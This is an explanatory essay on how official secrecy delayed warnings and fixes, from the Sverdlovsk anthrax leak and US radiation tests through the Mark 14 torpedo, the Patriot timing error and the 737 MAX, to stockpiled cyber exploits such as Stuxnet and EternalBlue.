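In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible.

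Meselson went to Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom at least 66 had died. The researchers used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to find out where the patients had been during the day in early April.

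Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in this direction on 2 April. Infected meat would have made people ill wherever shops sold it, so this pattern is very strong evidence of a leak, but it does not show what went wrong inside the building. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ weapons program who later defected, said that a worker had removed a clogged filter without recording it in the logbook, but he had heard this second-hand.

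Some people probably died because the leak was kept secret. Victims fell ill between two days and about six weeks after it, and antibiotics usually prevent anthrax if taken before symptoms begin. Local doctors took about eight days to identify the disease. They then gave out antibiotics and vaccinated thousands of people, while officials warned the city about meat. It is unclear how soon the commanders at Compound 19 knew of the leak, so nobody can say how many lives an honest warning on the first day would have saved.

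### Why officials kept quiet

American officials had some good reasons for secrecy. If they had revealed the purpose of the Green Run, the Soviet Union might have learned how to disguise its plutonium plants. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but figures on the river's contamination could have helped an enemy estimate how much plutonium the plant was making. Officials also feared that an alarmed public would stop weapons tests they considered vital to the country's survival. ACHRE accepts that this can sometimes justify secrecy, but sets a high standard for it.

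ACHRE distinguishes secrecy about an activity's purpose or technical details from secrecy about its risks. A government can often warn people without explaining everything. In October 1957, less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale. Officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, although the prime minister kept the full accident report secret. ACHRE could not decide whether a similar warning would have been possible before the Green Run.

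In other cases, the records show that officials worried mainly about embarrassment or lawsuits, as when they decided in 1947 to withhold the plutonium injection reports. The following year, insurance officials at the AEC considered a study of blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers. Deseret News' *smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) quotes a memo in which they warned that releasing the study might "place a powerful weapon in the hands of a plaintiff's attorney". The AEC did not classify that study, but it restricted later ones.

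The Army tested radiological weapons 65 times at Dugway, Utah, between 1949 and 1952, scattering about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum. Its chief safety adviser, Joseph Hamilton, proposed a public announcement because uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might find the site anyway. Defense officials refused. Goodman found no sign of a security motive, only a wish to avoid public alarm. ACHRE is more cautious because the surviving papers do not record the reasons for every decision.

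Uranium miners suffered far more than the people around Dugway. The government knew that radon in the mines was dangerous, but it did not make the companies ventilate them properly or adequately warn the men. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government's response to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), quotes the committee's finding that warnings and ventilation would probably not have threatened national security.

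According to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), ACHRE judged that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more harm to people, communities and the government than the physical effects of the human experiments and deliberate releases. That is believable for the Green Run, but ventilation would have helped the miners much more than an honest history forty years later.

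### Paying for the harm

When a hazard is kept secret, the people it harms lose time to collect evidence and sue. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments therefore recommended paying experiment subjects who could not seek redress because officials had hidden the facts to avoid embarrassment or liability. President Clinton apologised in 1995, and the government settled with the 16 families of plutonium injection patients who had come forward by late 1996.

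People who lived downwind of the Nevada tests sued the federal government. A federal judge ruled for some of them in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the decision three years later because the law protected the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Claimants under the act had to show that they had lived in a listed area during a specified period and had a listed disease. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their cancer, which is almost impossible to do in an individual case.

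This rule is generous, but only to people inside the boundary. For 35 years the law excluded people who had lived near the first atomic test, in New Mexico. It also excluded Idaho, even though the state had four of the five counties with the highest average doses in the National Cancer Institute's 1997 estimates.

The program expired in 2024, and Congress revived and expanded it on 4 July 2025. It now covers people who lived anywhere in New Mexico, Idaho or Utah for at least a year during the relevant period, and payments to people exposed to fallout rose from $50,000 to $100,000. It also covers some communities near waste from the wartime bomb project, including parts of Missouri. By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible claimants (Justice Department, 2026). It had received more than 67,000 claims and approved more than 14,000 (EconoTimes,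 *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion*, 2026).

The expanded law still leaves out the people who lived downwind of Hanford. They had to sue the plant's contractors, and the last cases ended in 2015, 29 years after the government released the records. Hanford's former workers have separate programs. Washington State approved about three-quarters of 102 workers' claims from 2023 to mid-2026, but the Department of Energy appealed all but seven of those approvals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened*.

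Other governments also compensated victims late or only in part. Russia passed a law in 1993 to compensate people harmed by the Techa discharges and the Kyshtym explosion. In the Marshall Islands, which include Bikini and Rongelap, a claims tribunal awarded more than $2 billion for the effects of American tests but ran out of money before paying most of it.

People can also miss out on compensation because they never learned that they were exposed. East Idaho News' *After long fight, Idaho Downwinders stricken by cancer can get compensation* (2026) reports that Mary Alice Glen of Boise, Idaho, found out only in autumn 2025 that her family had lived in the path of the fallout. She had breast cancer in 1996 at age 37, and several of her relatives also had cancer. Nobody can tell whether the fallout caused any of their cancers. The deadline for claims is the end of 2027.

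## Why did military software fixes arrive too late?

Unlike the families who lived downwind of Hanford, soldiers and sailors who use a faulty weapon can usually see that something is wrong and know whom to tell. They still need the weapon's makers to believe them and send a repair in time. Software should help, because a corrected program fits on a tape. Repairs were also delayed before weapons used software, and American submarine crews suffered a particularly bad delay in the Second World War.

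### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of the newer American submarines when the United States entered the war in December 1941. It carried a secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, which sensed the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. Its designers wanted the torpedo to explode underneath a ship, where there was no armour.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, tested the exploder on a real target in May 1926. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it fired two torpedoes at an old submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two. The Bureau considered the test a success and did not repeat it before the war. It also hid the exploder from the fleet, which carried a dummy version without the magnetic feature. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, says that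 even the men working on the device had only a vague idea of what it was. Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war, so the secret was worth less than the Bureau thought.

On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four ships and hit none. Other crews had similar experiences. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Bureau at first blamed the captains, some of whom lost their commands.

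The Mark 14 torpedo had three serious faults, and each hid the next. It ran about 10 feet too deep, often too far below the target for the exploder to work. When crews corrected the depth, the exploder often went off early. When they switched off the exploder's magnetic feature, they found that many torpedoes hit the target without exploding because the impact jammed the firing pin.

| Fault | What ended it, or allowed crews to work around it | Time since *Sargo*'s attack |
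|---|---|---|
| Ran too deep | The Bureau told the fleet about the error on 1 August 1942 | 7 months |
| Exploded early | Admiral Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature switched off on 24 June 1943 | 18 months |
| Failed to explode on impact | The first submarine with modified firing pins sailed on 30 September 1943 | 21 months |

The submariners ran the decisive tests themselves, using equipment the Navy could have afforded in peacetime. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his crews in Australia fire torpedoes through a fishing net, without the Bureau's approval, and measure the height of the holes. The Bureau disputed the result, so he repeated the test. By then, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League reports that in 1943 his men dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed.

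Secrecy explains the magnetic fault better than the others. Few people could examine the exploder, and the official history concludes that the rules protecting it also hid its defects from the Bureau. Secrecy had much less to do with the depth error. The instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth in tests misread the water pressure in the same way as the mechanism that controlled the depth, so each seemed to confirm the other. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Exercises also hid the error because crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid the cost of damaging either.

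The Bureau had earlier warnings. In 1938, during destroyer practice off California, torpedoes came up with mud on their noses in 90 feet of water. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941 the Bureau's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but according to the Naval Submarine League, nobody told the submarine commands at the time.

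The crews sometimes weakened their own case. Cox writes that some captains secretly disabled the exploder and exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing extra torpedoes. In mid-1943 the submarine command reported only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The official history says this figure was false, but it supported the Bureau's mistaken disbelief of the crews.

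### Patriot and one tenth of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to protect the area but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, traces the failure to the battery's computer.

When the Patriot's radar found something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next. It then searched only the range gate, a small region around that point. The computer accepted the object as a Scud if it appeared there and otherwise dropped it as a false alarm.

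The prediction depended on the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and goes on repeating. The computer kept 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest, which made its tenth too small by

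0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

The clock counted 3,600,000 tenths in 100 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for about that long. Its calculated time was therefore wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO says this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which assumes a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would have been about 575 metres. Both figures are far beyond the 137 metres at which the Patriot would lose its target.

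A few months later, the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that rounding alone could not have caused this, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the crew switched on the computer. If two pulses were exactly one second apart after 100 hours, and the computer converted both times with the shortened tenth, both would be about 0.3433 seconds too low. The difference between them would be 0.999999 seconds, an error of a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

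When programmers adapted the Patriot to track fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer could therefore subtract a shortened time from an accurate one, which was less safe than using the old conversion everywhere. In the same example, it would calculate an interval of 1.3433 seconds instead of one second and look 687 metres too far along the Scud's path.

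Skeel's explanation is more convincing than GAO's because it accounts for why the two errors did not cancel, though he does not say who told him about the missed places. It also means haste may have caused the fault as well as delaying the fix. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

### Fifteen days in February

The Army had the information it needed two weeks before the strike. The delivery dates in this table come from *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), and the rest comes from GAO.

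| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20% after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the range gate, and says a software change is coming |
| 23 | Tapes with the new software leave the United States |
| 24 | The tapes reach Riyadh, without the highest delivery priority |
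| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks at Dhahran |
| 26 | The new software reaches Dhahran |

Israeli crews noticed the fault because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders refused to use the recorders, fearing that one might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis reported the fault, and the project office wrote a correction within just five days.

The Patriot project office warned other crews about "very long" runs but did not tell them how long that was. The Patriot would lose its target once its range gate had shifted by 50%. The Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and because the shift grew in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the data to calculate this limit because they assumed that no crew would leave a Patriot running long enough for the shift to matter.

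The crews could also have managed without the tapes by switching the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. The office could have told every battery to do this in the message it sent four days before the strike.

Secrecy explains little of the delay. The Israelis shared their data with a foreign army, and the office was free to write to its own users. But the office didn't know accurately how those users ran their equipment, which a single telephone call to Dhahran might have corrected. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia it guarded the same airfield for days.

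A restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers, though. It would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Patriot again, in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot computers made the opposite error, identifying missiles that were not there, as nuclear warning systems have done. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

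The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that the criteria for this kind of missile were so broad that a friendly aircraft could match them. The board also criticised the crew's training and the rules for opening fire, and thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

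It is debatable whether this was a software failure, because the program seems to have applied its criteria correctly. People had chosen bad criteria and then trusted the result. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The armed forces had known about this weakness for years, whereas in 1991 the Army had two weeks to act on a warning.

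### Two disputed helicopter and tiltrotor crashes

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. Most of the passengers were intelligence and security specialists from Northern Ireland. The helicopter was a new version of the Chinook that had computer-controlled engines.

A contractor had already checked less than a fifth of the software's code, found 486 anomalies and stopped. The defence ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down would not recommend the aircraft for service because it could not verify the software. Its staff suspended their own test flights the day before the crash, but the RAF was still flying passengers in the aircraft.

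None of this proves that software caused the crash. Investigators found no sign of engine failure, and both engines appeared to have been producing similar power at impact. The ministry maintained that the anomalies were not dangerous. The Chinook carried no flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder, so neither side could prove its case.

Two senior officers nevertheless found the dead pilots guilty of gross negligence, which RAF rules allowed only when there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The government set the verdict aside in 2011 after an independent review by a retired judge, Lord Philip, but he did not conclude that the software was to blame. The ministry had put the aircraft into service despite its own testers' objections and without equipment that might have shown whether the testers were right.

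Software's part in the V-22 crash of 11 December 2000 is clearer. The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The aircraft was approaching its base in North Carolina when a hydraulic line burst after rubbing against a bundle of wires. A warning light came on, and the pilots pressed a reset button, as their procedures required. A software fault made each press change the thrust of the two rotors abruptly and unevenly. The pilots kept pressing the button, lost control and crashed, and all four Marines aboard died.

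Marine Corps investigators blamed the combination of the hydraulic failure and the software fault. The V-22 had backup hydraulics, so the burst line alone should have been survivable, and the software fault was harmless until the pilots had a reason to press the button. Testing the button with a failed hydraulic line might have revealed the fault before anyone flew with it. The Marines grounded the aircraft and resumed flights in May 2002, after changes to the hydraulics and software.

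### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was also too late with a software fix for the 737 MAX, even though airlines, regulators and journalists can all examine a civilian airliner's crashes. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing had still not released the fix when another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia 132 days later, on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of it, much as American sailors in the 1930s had never heard of the Mark 6 exploder.

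The evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. When MCAS began pushing the nose down, they switched off the motor it was using and landed safely. Their report to the maintenance staff did not mention switching off the motor, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning.

Boeing issued a bulletin eight days after the first crash. It described the symptoms and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor, but did not name MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines a few days later and began changing the software. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair.

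The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor. By then they were flying so fast that they could not move the tail surfaces by hand, so they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's interim warning was more specific than the Army's message about Patriot, but it still relied on a wrong assumption about what users could do.

The Army wrote its correction in five days and delivered it in 15, while Boeing had not finished after 132. The comparison is slightly unfair because Boeing had to redesign a flight-control function and get it certified, and the Army was at war. Still, public scrutiny did not make Boeing's repair quick. Scrutiny had more effect after the second crash. Chinese regulators grounded the aircraft the next day, most others followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. Congress later published many of Boeing's internal messages. The FAA let the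 aircraft return to service in November 2020, with software that compared two sensors.

### Who tests the weapons now?

In 1943 the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance ordered that no torpedo device enter service until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. Forty years later Congress applied the same idea to all major weapons by creating a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services still run their own tests, but DOT&E approves the plans, assesses the results and reports to Congress. It does not answer to the officers who want to buy the weapon. In November 2000, weeks before the V-22 crash, DOT&E reported that the aircraft was not yet suitable for operations, largely because it was unreliable.

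In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said the office was doing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

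DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and had less office space secure enough for reading classified material. The staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

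GAO identified a risk but no case in which it had already happened. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's staff had partly recovered to 45 civilian positions by September 2025. But in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes. Those programs have less time to find their own faults, so they may need an independent tester more than slower programs do.

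Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is partly right, since troops can also die waiting for a weapon that is still in testing. The Army sent Patriots to the Gulf before it knew much about Scuds, and could hardly have waited. But the torpedo crews received an untested weapon and spent 21 months in combat doing the testing that the Bureau should have done.

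On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon also removed 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view. It said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military identity card to see them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the public reports help ensure the military fixes dangerous faults. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the Pentagon to post the reports online.

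The Pentagon's worry about AI is reasonable for new reports, but it comes too late for the old ones, which were public for years. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has put archived copies online. Congress will still receive future reports, but soldiers' families, journalists and engineers outside the Pentagon won't see them unless someone leaks them or the Pentagon decides to release them.

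## What happened when secret cyber weapons spread beyond their targets?

Unlike the Mark 14 torpedo, whose faults mainly endangered the crews who fired it, a cyber weapon can endanger its owner's own country even when it works perfectly. This is because it usually depends on a zero-day, a software flaw that its finder knows about but the software's maker and users do not. If American spies can use a flaw in Windows to enter an Iranian computer, somebody else can use it to enter an American hospital's computers. The spies could protect the hospital by telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the fix would also reach Iran, and their tool would stop working there.

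Thieves can also copy and reuse these tools. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of one to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The theft of a hacking tool is harder to notice than the theft of a missile, because copying a file leaves the original in place. But the tool's owner can help the manufacturer fix the flaw it exploits, which stops every copy from working on computers whose users install the fix.

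### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers designed it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by running the centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

Workers at Natanz normally replaced up to 10% of its roughly 8,700 centrifuges a year. In early 2010, international inspectors reviewed their camera footage and found that workers had replaced 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months, according to Zetter (2011). Iran did not have to explain why, so the inspectors, who were the first outsiders to see the damage, could not learn the cause.

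A small Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 while helping an Iranian customer whose computer kept restarting. The American security company Symantec started work on it on 13 July, according to its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). By the end of September, Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran. The worm recorded the time and place of each infection, presumably for its makers. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that Symantec's analysts used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran that the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010.

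The analysts also worked out that the worm reprogrammed industrial controllers, which nobody had publicly disclosed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) still described the likely target as something like a gas pipeline or power plant. Other analysts found that the arrangement of machines the code looked for matched the centrifuges at Natanz.

Stuxnet did little on most of the computers it reached, because its makers had set it to sabotage only equipment with a particular configuration. But criminals soon began exploiting the same Windows flaws that the worm had used to spread. Microsoft repaired the best known of these flaws in August 2010. More than four years later, a researcher showed that the repair was incomplete, and Microsoft had to issue another.

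The *New York Times* reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it escape from Natanz. Neither government has officially admitted this. The newspaper also reported that President Obama let the operation continue after learning of the escape. If the report is right, the people who understood the worm best did not warn the owners of the infected computers.

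### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had a tool called EternalBlue that exploited another flaw in Windows. Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about it, former employees said in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation. The agency kept using the tool for more than five years.

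In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some other NSA tools. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators thought an NSA operative had carelessly left the files on an outside computer about three years earlier. They doubted that the files came from a leaker or a break-in at NSA headquarters. The agency reportedly knew about the mistake and watched for signs that anyone else was using the tools. It saw none, so it did not warn the manufacturers. But the lack of signs was weak evidence that nobody had taken the tools, because a thief can keep a copy for years before using it.

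| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By spring 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools |
| By March 2017 | The NSA learns that thieves have EternalBlue and warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a repair |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | Attackers use it in WannaCry |
| 27 June 2017 | Attackers use it in NotPetya |

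WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, in at least 150 countries. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the losses at about $4 billion. The British government put the cost to its National Health Service at £92 million, and hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea.

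NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their files. The American and British governments said the Russian military had launched it against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. A White House estimate, which the former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to WIRED in 2018, put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Both figures are rough. NotPetya also had other ways of spreading, so EternalBlue was not responsible for all of the damage.

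### Why the repair came too late for many users

Users had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA had warned Microsoft but did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. People running hospital computers therefore saw the patch as just another update in a busy month.

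Even a louder warning might not have been enough. The NHS's computer agency told hospitals to install the repair in March and again in April. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running an unrepaired or unsupported version of Windows, and that the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed the advice. NotPetya spread even after WannaCry had been on front pages for weeks. Large organisations delay updates because they must test them first, and an update that stops a scanner working can also harm patients.

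Most of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a fix in March. Older software made the problem worse, because Microsoft had stopped providing free security updates for Windows XP in 2014 and released this fix to all XP users only after the attack began.

An article in The Conversation argues, probably rightly, that the NSA could have protected many more people by telling Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier. A patch in 2012 would also have shown criminals where to look, but they would have had to build their own weapon, while in 2017 they could download a finished one. Unnamed NSA officials defended keeping the flaw secret, saying they needed it to gather foreign intelligence, but outsiders cannot judge what that intelligence was worth.

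### How the US government decides

The government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to choose between telling a manufacturer about a flaw and keeping the flaw secret. The process dates from 2010, but officials said in 2014 that they had needed to "reinvigorate" it. It is not publicly known whether EternalBlue ever went through the process.

U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out these steps:

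1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other member agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the decision and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, they start discussions within seven business days.
4. A review board decides any case they cannot settle, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the NSA and CIA but also the Treasury, Commerce and other civilian departments.
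5. An agency that objects to the decision can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the manufacturer, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The board considers how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is to spies and police. The policy favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. But agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can restrict what the board may disclose. The NSA also administers the process that decides what happens to its own tools, a conflict of interest much like that of the AEC, which both ran the bomb plants and inspected them.

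The White House published this charter on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. *Document* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces the accompanying statement. Until then, the public had seen only a heavily redacted description of the process and an official's list of questions. The charter named the agencies and criteria and committed the government to annual reports. According to a report for 2023, the government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret. The report did not give the number of flaws the government was still keeping secret.

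### How long does a flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has the best data on this question. It uses records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group that had built or collected them between 2002 and 2016.

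The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter about ten years or longer. Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that in a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

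The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* explains how both sides can use these figures. Supporters of stockpiles say that disclosing a flaw protects few people if rivals would probably not have found it. Opponents reply that there is still some risk of rivals finding it, and that the public remains exposed throughout the seven years a flaw may last.

At a 5.7% chance of discovery per year, a single flaw is fairly safe to keep for a year, but the risk grows over a longer period or with a larger stockpile. If the rate is constant, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943⁵). For an agency with 50 flaws, the chance that outsiders find at least one in a single year is about 95% (1 − 0.943⁵⁰), assuming the flaws are independent, and the agency can expect them to find two or three.

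Critics doubt that RAND's sample is typical. It was small and came from one source, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that it measured how often flaws became public, which misses flaws that a foreign spy agency also finds and keeps secret. Brown, an exploit seller, told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year. Harvard researchers, including Trey Herr, studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software and estimated that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Their sample was larger than RAND's, but it contained flaws already reported, which are probably easier to find than the ones spies keep. At a 2017 panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues called public research on the subject sparse.

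None of these estimates covers theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. An agency could judge correctly that no rival will find a flaw and still have the tool that exploits it stolen.

### The CIA's stolen tools

In March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, WikiLeaks began releasing descriptions of the CIA's hacking tools. A CIA employee had taken the files the year before. He may have copied as much as 34 terabytes, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*.

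The CIA's own task force found that the unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its systems, and that everyday security had become "woefully lax". The unit also hadn't prepared ways to limit the damage if its tools got out. *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the task force's admission that if a hostile state had stolen the files without publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

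Compartmentation might have helped here. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the CIA had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, so one man could reach far more than his job required. But at Oak Ridge, by Feynman's account, compartmentation had kept a safety warning from people who needed it. A secret program therefore has to limit who can access its weapons while making sure that warnings about them reach the people who need them.

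The public learned of these findings three years later, and only because someone used the report as evidence in a court case. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### An iPhone kit in 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that at least three groups used in 2025. Google first found parts of it in February, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not tell how the kit had spread and did not say who built it.

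Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had built at least part of the iPhone hacking kit. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* that the kit was meant for Western spies. The US government has not confirmed this.

Peter Williams, Trenchant's former general manager, stole eight exploit components from the company over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, which Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies as Operation Zero. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million but does not mention Coruna. In *Possible US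 Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, Schneier (2026) thinks Williams's sales explain how the kit reached Russia. That is plausible, but no public evidence shows that the components he sold were the ones in Coruna.

In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the most important flaws the kit exploited, over a year before Google caught anyone using the kit. Up-to-date iPhones were safe from it, and its later victims, like many of WannaCry's, had not installed an available fix.

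### AI and the pressure to disclose
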